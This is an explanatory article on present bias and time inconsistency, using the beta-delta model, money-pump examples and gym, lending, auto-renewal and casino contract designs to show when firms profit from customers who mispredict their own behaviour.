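# How firms profit from present-biased customers, and what this shows about when inconsistency over time costs money

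## Present bias, naivety and sophistication

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is pleasant or unpleasant now, beyond ordinary discounting of the future. Someone with present bias plans to start saving next month, but when that month comes she would rather wait until the month after, so her choices at different dates conflict. In theory, a trader who knows this can offer her a series of exchanges that she accepts willingly but that leave her with less than she began with. In practice, gyms, lenders and subscription sellers offer contracts that earn more from customers who misjudge their own later behaviour. Whether such contracts are a version of the trader's scheme depends on why the customer loses money. Her preferences may conflict, but she may also hold false beliefs about herself or forget to cancel.

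In *Present Bias*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) date the idea at least to the ancient Greeks. Psychologists studying how animals respond to delay gave it a mathematical form in the 1960s and 1970s, and economists began studying it seriously after David Laibson's 1994 dissertation.

### The beta-delta model

Economists ordinarily assume that people discount the future at a constant rate: each further period of delay multiplies the value of a benefit by the same factor, δ (delta), a little below 1. The beta-delta model adds one more factor, β (beta), which applies once to everything that is not happening now. If u stands for the satisfaction a person gets in a period, her preferences at time t are

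Uₜ = uₜ + β · (δ·uₜ₊₁ + δ²·uₜ₊₂ + δ³·uₜ₊₃ + …)

The weights on successive periods, starting with the present, are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. This is ordinary discounting when β equals 1, but a β below 1 adds an extra drop between the present and the next period only.

That drop always falls between today and tomorrow, so the trade-off a person makes between two given days changes when the first of them arrives. As Laibson pointed out in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), a person looking ahead from today trades off tomorrow against the day after at the rate δ, but once tomorrow arrives she trades off the same two days at the rate βδ. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, had already proved more generally that people who weigh future dates by how far off they are can count on keeping to their plans only if they discount at a constant rate.

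A present-biased customer with a β of 0.8 chooses between $100 today and $110 tomorrow. Her δ is so close to 1 over a single day that we can ignore it. Tomorrow's $110 is worth 0.8 × 110 = $88 to her today, so she takes the $100. If both payments are moved a month away, β applies to both, so she compares $80 with $88 and prefers to wait the extra day. When the month is up, she compares $100 with $88 again and abandons her plan to wait. Any β below 100/110, about 0.91, produces this preference reversal. An ordinary discounter never reverses, because if she is impatient enough to take the $100 today, she is impatient enough to take it in a month.

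O'Donoghue and Rabin stress that discounting applies to satisfaction at the moment a person feels it, not to the dates of payments. Anyone with savings or a credit card can take the larger sum and spend on whatever day she likes, so work is a clearer example than money. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), they suppose that nearly everyone, asked on 1 February, would rather do seven hours of an unpleasant job on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but that on 1 April most would put it off. With β at 0.8, a person in February weighs 5.6 units of unpleasantness for working on 1 April against 6.4 for 15 April. On 1 April, she weighs 7 against 6.4.

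Plain impatience can hardly explain the same behaviour. Someone who discounts at a constant rate and cares just 1 per cent more about today than tomorrow must value a day one year off at 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 0.026, of today, and nobody cares that little about next year. O'Donoghue and Rabin therefore argue that noticeable impatience over days is by itself evidence of present bias. They also think that β and δ capture the psychology better than the smooth hyperbola psychologists prefer, because most of the bias concerns the present moment, but they concede that little direct evidence compares the two.

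*Looking for Evidence of Time-Inconsistent Preferences in Asset Market Data* (Kocherlakota, 2001) defines preferences as time-inconsistent when they change over time without new information, so a person who changes her mind after learning something is not being inconsistent. In the paper's example, Jan is on her way to a bar and would like to sign a binding contract that limits her to four beers, because she knows that after the fourth she will want a fifth.

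### What people believe about their later selves

Jan foresees the fifth beer, but many people do not foresee such choices, and Strotz distinguished the two cases. Someone who fails to recognise the conflict becomes a "spendthrift" who revises one plan after another, while someone who recognises it can commit herself in advance or, if she cannot, choose the best plan among those she will follow. Strotz's mathematics and Laibson's 1997 model both covered only people who recognise the conflict. In Laibson's model, consumers put their wealth into assets that are slow to sell, which keeps it from their later selves.

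In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) describe all the cases by adding a second parameter, the β that a person expects to have in future. A sophisticated agent expects her true β. A naive agent expects a β of 1, so she believes she will later do whatever she now wants done later. A partially naive agent expects a β between her true β and 1, so she anticipates some present bias, but less than she will have. Naive and partially naive agents are wrong only about themselves, and may know every price and clause of the contract.

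*Doing It Now or Later* uses an example to show how much this belief matters. Suppose you must spend one of the next four Saturdays writing a report, and will miss that day's film. The films get better each week, and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to you. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever you write it. Let β be ½, and ignore δ.

An agent without present bias writes the report on the first Saturday and loses 3. The naive agent compares losing 3 now with half of next week's 5, which is 2.5, and waits. On the second Saturday she compares 5 with half of 8 and waits again. On the third she compares 8 with half of 13, which is 6.5, and waits once more. On the fourth she has to write the report and misses the best film of the month. Each time, waiting was sensible given her forecast that she would write the report the following week, but that forecast was wrong on the first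 two Saturdays.

The sophisticated agent reasons backwards. She knows that on the third Saturday she would put the report off, so on the second Saturday waiting means losing 13 on the fourth. Half of 13 is 6.5, which is more than 5, so she writes the report on the second Saturday. She knows this on the first Saturday, so she can watch the mediocre film and delay the report by only a week.

O'Donoghue and Rabin then reverse the example so that the pleasure is immediate. An agent has a coupon for one film, and the films on four successive Saturdays are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. A patient agent would wait for the last. The naive agent plans to do the same but uses the coupon on the third Saturday, when 8 now beats half of 13. The sophisticated agent does worse and uses it on the first Saturday, on the film worth 3. She foresees that she would give in on the third Saturday, so on the second she would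 take 5 rather than wait for half of 8. Because she foresees that too, she takes 3 at once rather than wait for half of 5.

| Agent | True β | Believed β | Film missed for the report | Film seen with the coupon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 1 | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Sophisticated | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Partially naive | 0.5 | 0.7 | 13 | 8 |
| Naive | 0.5 | 1 | 13 | 8 |

In the partially naive row, the agent expects a beta of 0.7. She knows that she has a problem but still loses as much on the report as an agent who suspects nothing, because 0.7 is just high enough for her to trust herself on the third Saturday. If she expected a beta of 0.6, she would behave like the sophisticated agent. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove more generally that severe procrastination in any particular setting requires some minimum of naivety, but that any degree of naivety, however slight, leads to severe procrastination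 in some setting. They also show that a better menu of options can make procrastination worse. An employee who would immediately join a pension plan with a single fund may never join one with many, because she always intends to work out the best choice soon.

The report and the coupon are examples of two classes of product. Investment goods, such as exercise, have an immediate cost and a delayed benefit. Leisure goods have an immediate benefit and a delayed cost, and the standard example is spending on credit. Naive customers overestimate how much they will exercise and underestimate how much they will borrow. A firm that recognizes these errors can set its prices to take advantage of them.

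Sophistication can sometimes be more harmful than naivety. For one-off tasks with bounded stakes, a slight present bias can severely harm naive people when the costs are immediate, and sophisticated people when the rewards are immediate. Sophistication does reliably create a demand for commitment. The sophisticated coupon holder would gladly bind herself to a later film, whereas a naive one sees no reason to pay for a restriction she expects never to need.

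### Why one set of answers cannot show inconsistency

The reversal between $100 and $110 contains two separate facts. On a single day, the person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, and she also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. These answers do not contradict each other, since they concern different payments. A contradiction arises only if, a month later, she takes the $100 that she had planned to pass up. Experimenters have often collected the first two answers and inferred the later act. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, sets out what that inference takes for granted, by separating three properties:

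- *Stationarity*: on any given day, adding the same delay to both options leaves her ranking unchanged.
- *Time invariance*: her ranking depends on how far off the payments are and not on the calendar, so she answers "now or in a week?" in April as she did in March.
- *Consistency over time*: she ranks the same dated payments the same way, whatever day you ask her.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. The beta-delta model assumes time invariance, because β and δ never change, so a person in the model who violates stationarity must be inconsistent. Real people's preferences may not be time-invariant, so people can violate stationarity and still be consistent. Strotz gives the example of someone who plans to drink champagne on his birthday. The drink would be less appealing a week earlier or later, which violates stationarity, but he still wants to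 follow the plan as the day approaches. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz goes further and denies that stationarity has any intuitive appeal as a requirement on preferences.

Halevy tested all three properties on first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. The students chose between $100 and various sums, from $99 to $110, a week later. At the first session they answered one list in which the $100 was immediate and one in which it was four weeks away. Four weeks on, they answered again about those same two dates, now "today" and "in a week". The early and the late answers had an equal chance of counting for payment. For 117 students Halevy compared the sums at which they switched to the later payment:

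| Pattern of answers | Students | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three properties hold | 41 | 35% |
| Consistent, but not stationary | 15 | 13% |
| Stationary, but inconsistent | 25 | 21% |
| Time-invariant, but neither stationary nor consistent | 12 | 10% |
| None of the three holds | 24 | 21% |

About 48 per cent of the students were consistent over time, or 60 per cent if differences of one dollar are ignored. With only the first session, a researcher would have missed 25 students who gave orderly answers that day but later departed from them, and would have wrongly classed as inconsistent 15 who later did exactly what they had said. Three of the 117 students fitted the textbook pattern, a steady present bias that shows on the first day and takes effect on the later one. Of the 61 inconsistent students, 37 grew more impatient as the money came near, a majority too small to rule out chance.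 The shares were similar in another group of 59, whom Halevy did not tell beforehand what the later session would contain.

Lack of cash is one likely reason why someone's patience would change between March and April. Of the 25 students who chose the immediate $100 in every row of a list, only 4 gave time-invariant answers. Distrust of the experimenter can produce the opposite pattern. A student who doubts that future payments will arrive insists on money now but keeps to her plan for later.

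These shares are weak evidence of how common present bias is in eating or exercise, since the students were choosing money. O'Donoghue and Rabin cite an experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger that found present bias in choices about effort but not about money. Halevy doubts the contrast, because those subjects made their first decisions about effort in a laboratory and their later ones online. Whatever the good, you have to ask the same person about the same dates at least twice to establish dynamic inconsistency.

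### Three kinds of loss

Even when a person is inconsistent, it takes a further argument to show that she loses by it, and "loss" can mean three things.

Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, describe a money pump, or Dutch book, as a sequence of trades that strictly reduces what the consumer started with. A naive consumer who faces a single trader can lose this way in two trades. We can call the result a loss without a theory of welfare, because she would not prefer the smaller bundle at any date.

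A present-biased person may end up worse off by her long-run preferences, which are her preferences with β set to 1. By this measure the naive report writer loses 10 compared with a person without present bias, and the sophisticated one loses 2. No trader is involved, so nobody gains from these losses. Strotz doubted that the long-run view should decide. He wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals", and we have no obvious way to add up their interests. An alternative is to count something as a loss only if the person would agree at every date. O'Donoghue and Rabin find this too strict, since it rules out an improvement that she welcomes at nearly every date if she objects at just one. In this example, the choice of standard affects only the sophisticated agent's small loss, which is open to dispute because on the first Saturday she really does prefer to wait a week.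 The naive agent's loss is real by either standard, because on each of the four Saturdays she would rather have the report done in the second week than in the fourth.

Finally, she may pay a firm more than an informed customer would. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, describes banks that sell accounts below cost and recover the money through add-on fees. Customers who foresee the fees make the effort to avoid them, so the bank recovers its losses from those who don't. Someone without present bias who never reads the list of charges pays just as much, as does someone who buys a $29.99 printer without asking what four years of ink will cost (about $2,400, at 500 pages a month). Such a customer loses only in comparison with what an informed customer pays. She may still be glad of the purchase and better off than if she had bought nothing.

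## A three-period money pump, and what competition does to it

The money pump is the hardest of these losses to dispute and the easiest to calculate. In Laibson's example there is one good and there are three days. A naive agent starts with a claim to three units on the first day, two on the second and one on the third, or (3, 2, 1) for short. She can move consumption from one day to another only by trading. Her satisfaction on each day is the natural logarithm of what she consumes, so each further unit adds less than the one before. With β at ½ and δ at 1, she ranks bundles as follows:

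Day 1: ln c₁ + ½·(ln c₂ + ln c₃)

Day 2: ln c₂ + ½·ln c₃

On day one she gives days two and three equal weight and, being naive, expects to keep doing so. When day two comes, she gives it twice the weight of day three.

### The trader's two offers

A lone trader can supply a unit on any day at the same cost, and he wants to buy her endowment of (3, 2, 1) for as few units as possible. She accepts any bundle she likes at least as much as her endowment, so he looks for the bundle with the fewest units among those she likes equally well.

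An extra unit on day one adds 1/c₁ to her satisfaction, and an extra unit on either later day adds half of 1/c. The trader spends least when these gains are equal, which happens when she gets twice as much on day one as on each of the other days. His offer therefore has the form (2x, x, x), and her indifference fixes x:

ln 2x + ½·(ln x + ln x) = ln 3 + ½·(ln 2 + ln 1)

The left side equals ln 2x² and the right side ln 3√2, so x² = 3/√2 and x is about 1.46. He offers her (2.91, 1.46, 1.46), a total of 5.83 units, and keeps 0.17.

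She accepts and consumes her 2.91. On day two she holds (1.46, 1.46), and the trader comes back. She now cares twice as much about today as about tomorrow, so the cheapest bundle that will satisfy her has the form (2y, y), with

ln 2y + ½·ln y = ln x + ½·ln x

This gives y = x/2^(2/3), or about 0.92. The trader offers her (1.84, 0.92) for the remainder and keeps another 0.16.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
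|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endowment | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| After the first trade | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 5.83 |
| After the second trade | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 5.67 |

She ends up with less on every day, and the trader has about 0.33 of her six units. If she hesitates because she is exactly indifferent, he can make each offer slightly better. The trader can also be a different person each day. Laibson models the example as a game in which each day's trader is a new monopolist who makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and these trades are the only equilibrium.

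A consistent person, who gave days two and three equal weight on both days, would also accept the first trade. The trader would earn the same 0.17 from her because he has no rivals, but she would get 1.46 units on day three instead of 1, and she would turn down the second offer. The naive agent pays once to move consumption from day two to day three and again to move it back. She loses only 5 to 6 per cent of what she had, because by day three she has nothing left to exchange.

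### The same present bias with a correct forecast

Now suppose the trader meets a sophisticated agent with the same β and the same endowment. When he offers her (2.91, 1.46, 1.46), she sees that on day two she would swap the remainder for (1.84, 0.92). She therefore judges the offer as if it were (2.91, 1.84, 0.92). On day one that is worth 1.330 to her and her endowment is worth 1.445, so she refuses.

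No other offer does better. Whatever she holds on day two, she and the trader will then exchange it for a bundle split two to one, so she treats every offer as some bundle (c₁, 2z, z). She accepts only if

ln c₁ + ½·(ln 2z + ln z) ≥ ln 3 + ½·ln 2

which simplifies to c₁·z ≥ 3. Such a bundle costs the trader c₁ + 3z units. The smallest that sum can be is 6, when c₁ is 3 and z is 1, and this is the endowment she already has. Anything else she would accept costs him more than the six units he gets in return.

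With a different endowment she might want to trade, and a monopolist could then profit from her as he could from any customer. He still could not leave her with less on every day, because she would foresee the whole sequence and do better by refusing the first offer. The two agents are equally inconsistent, since both have a β of ½ and change their ranking on day two, but the pump works only on the one who fails to predict the change.

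### What rival traders change

The trader's profit also depends on having no competitors. A rival could offer the naive agent slightly more for her endowment and still profit, and another could outbid that rival. If the bidding continues until nobody makes a profit, units on different days trade one for one. With six units to spend at those prices, she chooses (3, 1.5, 1.5) on day one. On day two she has three units left and rearranges them as (2, 1). She still changes her mind as she did before, but she ends up with her original endowment of (3, 2, 1).

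Laibson and Yariv prove that this protection is general. No money pump can occur in a competitive equilibrium, where all markets clear and everyone does what seems best to her given her beliefs. A consumer's preferences may conflict over time in any way, and she may hold any beliefs, right or wrong, about her own future behaviour. But her preferences must be time-separable, meaning that on each date she adds up a separate value for each day's consumption, so what she eats on Monday doesn't affect how much she wants on Tuesday. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, list the remaining conditions. She must always want more, each further unit must add less value than the last, and she must know future prices, which stay the same from one date to the next.

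Intuitively, competition removes the trader's margin. At fixed prices, a trade cannot change the market value of what the customer holds, so she could end up with less on every day only if she threw value away at some point. With separable preferences, she has no reason to do this in the three-day case, since anything extra she leaves for day two raises her consumption on both remaining days.

Without separability she may have a reason, even if she is sophisticated. In Laibson and Yariv's counterexample, which Selden and Wei adapt, the agent cares on day one only about c₃. On day two she maximises ln(c₁ + αc₂ + c₃) + c₂, where α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose α is ½ and units trade one for one. If she reaches day two with one unit, she consumes all of it. If she reaches day two with only half a unit, she saves all of it. On day one, therefore, an agent with one unit does best to give half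 of it away. Eating that half on day one would not help, because she would then consume the rest on day two. The counterexample requires someone who saves less, in absolute terms, the richer she is, so it is a weak reason to doubt the theorem in ordinary markets.

Trading costs are a more practical limit. In the 2004 version of their paper, Laibson and Yariv conclude that when trades are costly, Dutch books are plausible only if agents have inaccurate beliefs about their own future behaviour. Suppose each trade in the competitive example costs 0.1 units. The naive agent pays the fee on day one and moves to (2.95, 1.475, 1.475). On day two she pays it again and exchanges the remainder for (1.9, 0.95). She ends with (2.95, 1.9, 0.95), which is less than her endowment on every day, although no trader has made a profit. A sophisticated agent would foresee that she would later reverse the first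 trade, and would keep her endowment.

By the theorem, inconsistent people keep their wealth in a competitive market with free trade, so the absence of money pumps there is no evidence that people are consistent. This also undermines two arguments that Laibson says economists commonly make. One is that inconsistent people would trade themselves into bankruptcy and so cannot matter much to the economy. The other is that inconsistent preferences must be rare because we rarely see anyone being pumped.

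People's consumption may not reveal the inconsistency either. Selden and Wei explain that with logarithmic utility, naive and sophisticated agents who face the same prices consume the same amounts. The share of her wealth that such an agent spends today does not depend on how she expects to divide the rest. In the example both choose (3, 2, 1), and so would a consistent person who gave the three days weights of 1, ⅔ and ⅓. A lone trader could still exploit the naive agent, because he can choose his offers to suit her preferences each day.

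### An outcome that every self ranks lower

Competition can still leave an inconsistent person worse off. Laibson gives a sophisticated agent the same preferences as before but an endowment of (2.5, 2, 1.5). She again has six units, and she can trade them one for one. She knows that on day two she will split whatever remains two to one. If she consumes z on day three, she will have consumed 2z on day two, which leaves 6 − 3z for day one. She therefore maximises

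ln(6 − 3z) + ½·(ln 2z + ln z)

The maximum is at z = 1, so she ends up with (3, 2, 1). We can compare the two bundles from the standpoint of each day, counting only consumption from that day onwards:

| Standpoint | Value of (2.5, 2, 1.5) | Value of (3, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1.466 | 1.445 |
| Day 2 | 0.896 | 0.693 |
| Day 3 | 0.405 | 0 |

She ranks the outcome below her endowment on all three days, and also under her long-run preferences. But this is not a money pump, because she consumes more on day one than she started with and still gets six units in total.

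She trades on day one, even though she foresees all this, because she cannot keep her endowment by leaving it alone. If she does nothing on day one, she will have 3.5 units on day two and will rearrange them as 2.33 and 1.17. From the standpoint of day one, (2.5, 2.33, 1.17) is worth 1.417, less than the 1.445 she gets from (3, 2, 1). Since she will consume more of her savings tomorrow than she now wants, she prefers to consume some of them today. She would be better off if the market were shut on both days.

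In principle, a competitive market could sell her a commitment device that nobody could undo, which would let her lock in (3, 1.5, 1.5), the bundle she likes best on day one. Laibson doubts that this would often work. The contract would have to allow for every event that might make her need the money early, and a binding contract signed by mistake is dangerous. Another firm could also undo the commitment, for instance by lending to her against the locked savings.

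A naive agent with the same endowment also ends up at (3, 2, 1), but on day one she expects to end up at (3, 1.5, 1.5). By that forecast, she gains 0.04 from trading. Judged from day two, she loses 0.20, and judged from day three, she loses 0.41. Laibson adds the three figures and finds that total perceived well-being falls. Anyone who shares Strotz's doubts about summing the interests of different selves can ignore that total, but the result in the table above doesn't depend on such a sum.

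### Contracts signed on a wrong forecast

Gyms and lenders sign up a customer once and collect from her later, rather than trading dated units at posted prices. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, in *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, call the argument that competition protects such customers too "safety-in-markets". If each customer will later pay $50 in charges that she overlooks when she signs, she is worth $50 more to whichever firm attracts her. Rival firms therefore cut their sign-up prices by $50, and she pays the same in total as if she had understood all the charges. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2018), in *Behavioral Industrial Organization*, point out that on this argument competition helps naive customers more than informed ones, because a monopolist charges both groups everything they think the product is worth, and naive customers then pay the hidden charges on top.

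*Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2010) argues that this protection fails when customers misjudge themselves. A customer compares contracts by what she expects to do under each, so firms compete to offer the contract that looks best given her mistaken forecast. Her actual behavior under the contract affects the firm's profits but not her choice of firm.

*Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Gottlieb and Zhang, 2020) gives a three-period example of the mechanism. A fully naive agent has a β of ½, a δ of 1 and a total income of one unit. Her satisfaction in each period is the square root of what she consumes. If a contract fixed her consumption in advance, she would choose ⅔ now and ⅙ in each of the two later periods, a plan she values at 1.22.

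A firm can profit by offering her 0.30 now and a choice in the second period. She can wait and receive 1.85 in the third period, or she can take 0.30 at once and only 0.09 in the third. She is sure she will wait, so she also values this contract at 1.22. In the second period, however, waiting is worth 0.68 to her and taking the money is worth 0.69, so she takes it. The firm has paid out 0.68 units and keeps 0.32. If she had waited, it would have had to pay her more than twice her income.

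Competition returns the 0.32 to her, but the contract still misleads her. When profits reach zero in this example, she consumes 4/9 in each of the first two periods and 1/9 in the third. She signs because she expects to receive the promised 25/9 in the third period, which she never collects. She forecasts that the contract will be worth 1.5 to her, so a firm that offers the fixed split cannot win her back. What she actually gets is worth only 1.17 by her preferences at signing.

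The deceptive contract is slightly better than the fixed split by her long-run preferences (1.67 against 1.63), because the fixed split reflects her impatience in the first period. This complication doesn't arise in Heidhues and Kőszegi's own model of loans, where the borrower signs before any immediate temptation, so her preferences at signing are her long-run preferences. By that standard, a naive borrower is worse off than a sophisticated one, even though lenders earn no profit. Her later selves are also worse off, because they have more to repay.

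The borrower's loss in that model does not shrink as her mistake gets smaller. The lender sets the terms so that, when the time comes, she is only just willing to take the expensive option. If she were even slightly more patient, she would refuse it. A borrower who slightly overestimates her β therefore expects to refuse, and is as confident of this as one who thinks she has no present bias. This result depends on her being certain of her forecast. If she gives a high probability to her true β, a lender cannot mislead her by much. A borrower who underestimates her self-control loses nothing, because lenders have no profitable way to exploit that mistake.

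All of this is consistent with Laibson and Yariv. Their consumer can trade again every day at the going price, whereas a borrower with an exclusive contract faces a single lender once she has signed, much as the naive agent faced a single trader. Heidhues and Kőszegi accept that in their three-period model, a borrower who could refinance without a fee would never repay more than she expected. They add that over a longer period she might put off refinancing or refinance with another contract of the same type.

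Exclusive contracts can also help her. Gottlieb and Zhang find that the welfare loss from present bias shrinks toward zero as the contract gets longer. In each period she postpones the planned sacrifice to the next one, so her consumption stays smooth until the final period, which matters less the more periods there are. The result fails if she can sign with several firms at once, as credit-card customers do, because no firm can then hold her to a plan. It also fails if firms do not know how present-biased she is, or if the contract is about effort. The result concerns only how well her consumption is spread over time, and a monopolist offering a long contract would still leave her worse off than having no contract.

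Sometimes competition cannot return the profits to customers. To give back the large charges it will collect later, a firm may have to pay people to sign up, which attracts people who want only the payment. Heidhues and colleagues cite a finding that German banks earned €2,560 a year per customer from securities transactions. Even if an account cost €1,500 a year to run and the customer left after one year, a bank would have to give each new customer over €1,000 to compete the profit away. Many people would open accounts just for the cash, so banks offer much less and keep the difference. Heidhues and Kőszegi note in their 2018 survey that very generous offers can also make customers suspect a catch.

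Even a full refund does not help customers who should not have bought the product. Suppose a service costs $100 to provide, is worth $80 to each customer and carries $50 in charges that customers don't foresee. Competing firms will sell it for $50 up front. It looks like a bargain, so customers sign up and end up paying $100 for something worth $80 to them, while the firms only break even.

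## How a contract turns a wrong forecast into profit

A gym signs up members before anyone knows how they will feel on the day of a workout. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004), in *Contract Design and Self-Control*, built the standard model of such contracts. A firm offers a fixed fee, L, and a price per visit, p. After signing, the customer pays L and learns how much effort a visit would take that day. If she goes, she pays p and makes the effort at once, and the benefit comes later.

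### A fee and a price per visit

Let b be the delayed benefit, c the cost of the effort and a the firm's cost of serving a visit, all in dollars, with δ = 1. On the day of a visit, she discounts only the benefit, so she goes if c is below βb − p. When she signs, the fee p, the effort and the benefit all lie in the future. β discounts them equally, so she wants her later self to go whenever c is below b − p. She predicts that she will go when c is below β̂b − p, where β̂ is the β she expects to have.

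A monopolist sets L at the most she will pay, which is the net benefit she expects from her visits. He then loses a − p on each visit she actually makes. Suppose he lowers p by one cent. He can raise the fee by a cent for each visit she expects to make, and he gives up a cent on each visit she really makes. The lower price also leads to extra visits. She expects her later self to be only just willing to make them, counting β̂b of the benefit, so at signing each is worth (1 − β̂)b to her. Each extra visit that she really makes costs him a − p. At the best price, these effects balance:

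(a − p)·f(βb − p) = (1 − β̂)b·f(β̂b − p) + [F(β̂b − p) − F(βb − p)]

F(x) is the probability that a visit takes effort of at most x, and f(x) is the density of effort at x. The first term on the right is the commitment term, which arises because a customer who expects to be lazy will pay in advance for a low price per visit that gets her to the gym. The second term is overestimated use, the gap between the visits she expects to make and those she makes. The second term is zero for a sophisticated customer, and the first is zero for a fully naive one. Neither term can be negative, so the firm charges a present-biased customer less per visit than the visit costs the firm.

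Suppose there is one possible visit, which costs the firm $6. The customer's effort is equally likely to cost her anything from $0 to $20, the delayed benefit is $12, and β is ½. The density of a uniform distribution is constant, so it cancels out and leaves a − p = (1 − β̂)b + (β̂ − β)b = (1 − β)b. This equals $6 whatever she believes about her β, so the best price per visit is the firm's $6 cost minus $6, or zero.

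At that price she goes if the effort costs less than $6, which happens 30 per cent of the time. The naive customer expects to go whenever the effort costs less than $12, or 60 per cent of the time, with an average gain of $6 a visit, so she will pay up to $3.60. The sophisticated customer expects to go 30 per cent of the time, with an average gain of $9 a visit, and will pay up to $2.70.

| Customer | Price per visit | Expected chance of going | Actual chance | Fee | What the contract is worth to her | Monopolist's profit |
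|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No present bias | $6 | 30% | 30% | $0.90 | $0.90 | $0.90 |
| Sophisticated | $0 | 30% | 30% | $2.70 | $2.70 | $0.90 |
| Partially naive (β̂ = 0.75) | $0 | 45% | 30% | $3.38 | $2.70 | $1.58 |
| Naive | $0 | 60% | 30% | $3.60 | $2.70 | $1.80 |

The sophisticated customer is as inconsistent as the naive one, but she goes to the gym exactly as often as someone without present bias, and the firm earns no more from her than from that person. The naive customer pays $0.90 more than the contract is worth, which doubles the monopolist's profit. Competition would lower the fee to $1.80, the average cost of serving a customer. Both customers would then pay $1.80 for a contract worth $2.70, although the naive customer would expect it to be worth $3.60.

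Some of these results depend on effort being uniformly distributed. Suppose instead that efforts between $6 and $12 are half as likely as before, and that on the remaining days she cannot go at all. The sophisticated customer still gets free visits, because her best price is a − (1 − β)b under any distribution. The best price for the naive customer is now $2. She goes only 20 per cent of the time and pays a fee of $2.30 for a contract worth $1.60. Charging for visits loses the firm 10 cents of real benefit but gains it 25 cents from her mistake. Competition also no longer undoes all the harm. The fee falls to $0.80, but rivals still charge $2 a visit because that contract looks best to her. She therefore still misses workouts that were worth making.

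So the price below cost and the naive customer's overpayment to a monopolist are general results, unlike the equal prices, the equal attendance and the complete protection from competition. In the uniform case, the naive customer would lose the same $0.90 to a monopolist at any price per visit between $0 and $6, because she overestimates her attendance by the same share of days at each price. Free visits do her no harm in that case, and her whole loss comes from the fee.

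### When the pleasure comes first

For leisure goods, both terms change sign. A customer who expects to overindulge will pay for a contract whose high price restrains her. One who doesn't expect to overindulge ignores the price because she thinks she will seldom pay it. Either way, the firm sets the price above its cost.

Suppose a members' bar sells a drink that gives immediate pleasure, equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $20, and a hangover that costs $12 the next day. Serving it costs the bar nothing, and β is again ½. The bar's most profitable price is $6. At that price, a customer drinks whenever the pleasure exceeds $6 plus half of $12, which is 40 per cent of the time. A naive customer expects to drink only when it exceeds $6 plus the full $12, which is 10 per cent of the time. She pays $0.10 to join, and the bar earns $2.50 from her on average. A sophisticated customer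 would drink as often, but she would join only if the bar paid her $0.80, so the bar would earn $1.60.

These two examples explain why gyms favour flat fees, while businesses that sell temptation let customers in free and charge for what they do inside. They also show that prices alone are little guide to whether customers are sophisticated or naive, since a flat gym fee suits both sophisticated customers, who want the encouragement to go, and firms that profit from naive ones. To distinguish the two kinds of customer, a researcher has to compare how often members expect to go with how often they actually go, as studies of gym attendance have tried to do.

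### Why contracts renew by themselves

DellaVigna and Malmendier apply the same reasoning to leaving a contract. Suppose a customer joins a service for its free first month. After that, it costs $10 a month for a year and is of no use to her. To cancel, she has to make a phone call that she would pay $15 to avoid.

When the free month ends, she can call now, at a cost of 15, or pay another fee and call next month, at a total cost of 25. She counts next month's 25 as only 12.5 today, so she waits. If she is naive, she makes the same choice every month and pays $120 in all. A sophisticated customer might accept one month's delay but not two, because two months' delay would cost 35, which she counts as 17.5 today, more than the 15 for calling now.

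At signing, the naive customer expects to call to cancel as soon as the free month ends. She would refuse to pay $120 in advance, but she ignores the same sum spread over later months because she doesn't expect to pay it. A firm therefore gains by moving its charges from the start of the contract to the months after she expects to cancel. It also gains by making renewal automatic, because if she had to call to continue, her procrastination would end the payments instead of prolonging them.

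The firm profits from the customer's wrong forecast only if cancelling is moderately inconvenient. If it took a single click, she would cancel at once. If it took $200 worth of effort, she would know at signing that she would never cancel, and would consider the fees when deciding whether to sign.

Forgetting can produce the same contract without any present bias. Johnen (2019), in *Automatic-renewal contracts with heterogeneous consumer inertia*, studies customers who overestimate their chance of remembering to decide about renewal. A monopolist would like to charge them little at first and a lot after renewal. If it cannot tell customers apart, the low first price also attracts attentive customers who leave before the high price begins, so it limits its losses by making the renewal price less extreme. When firms compete, attentive customers choose offers designed for them, so firms can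 again raise the renewal price for forgetful customers.

The two explanations need different remedies. Several US states and the UK require firms to send a reminder before a contract renews, and Johnen finds that reminders are more likely to reduce exploitation than rules that make the renewal clause more prominent at signing. But the customer who puts off her phone call already remembers it every month, so a reminder gives her no new reason to call today.

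### Menus that sort customers by their forecasts

The monopolist in the gym example can charge naive and sophisticated customers different prices only if he knows who is naive. If he offered everyone the same pass at both $3.60 and $2.70, the naive customer would take the cheaper one. Changing the price per visit doesn't help, because the naive customer values the pass at $0.90 more than the sophisticated customer does, whatever the price per visit. If more than half his customers are naive, he does best to charge everyone $3.60 and lose the sophisticated customers.

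Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents*, show that a firm with more freedom in designing contracts can let customers sort themselves. In their example, a visitor to a casino wants to play a slot machine once and would pay $6 for it. After she has tried it, she will pay up to $5 for each of ten more games. The casino offers her a choice:

- *Standard fare*: $6 for each game.
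- *Promotion*: the first game is free, and ten more cost $49.99.

The naive visitor plans to play once, so she takes the promotion for the free game. She then plays all eleven games and pays $49.99. The sophisticated visitor knows she would do the same, so she chooses the standard fare. At $6 a game, she will stop after the first, because by then another game is worth only $5 to her.

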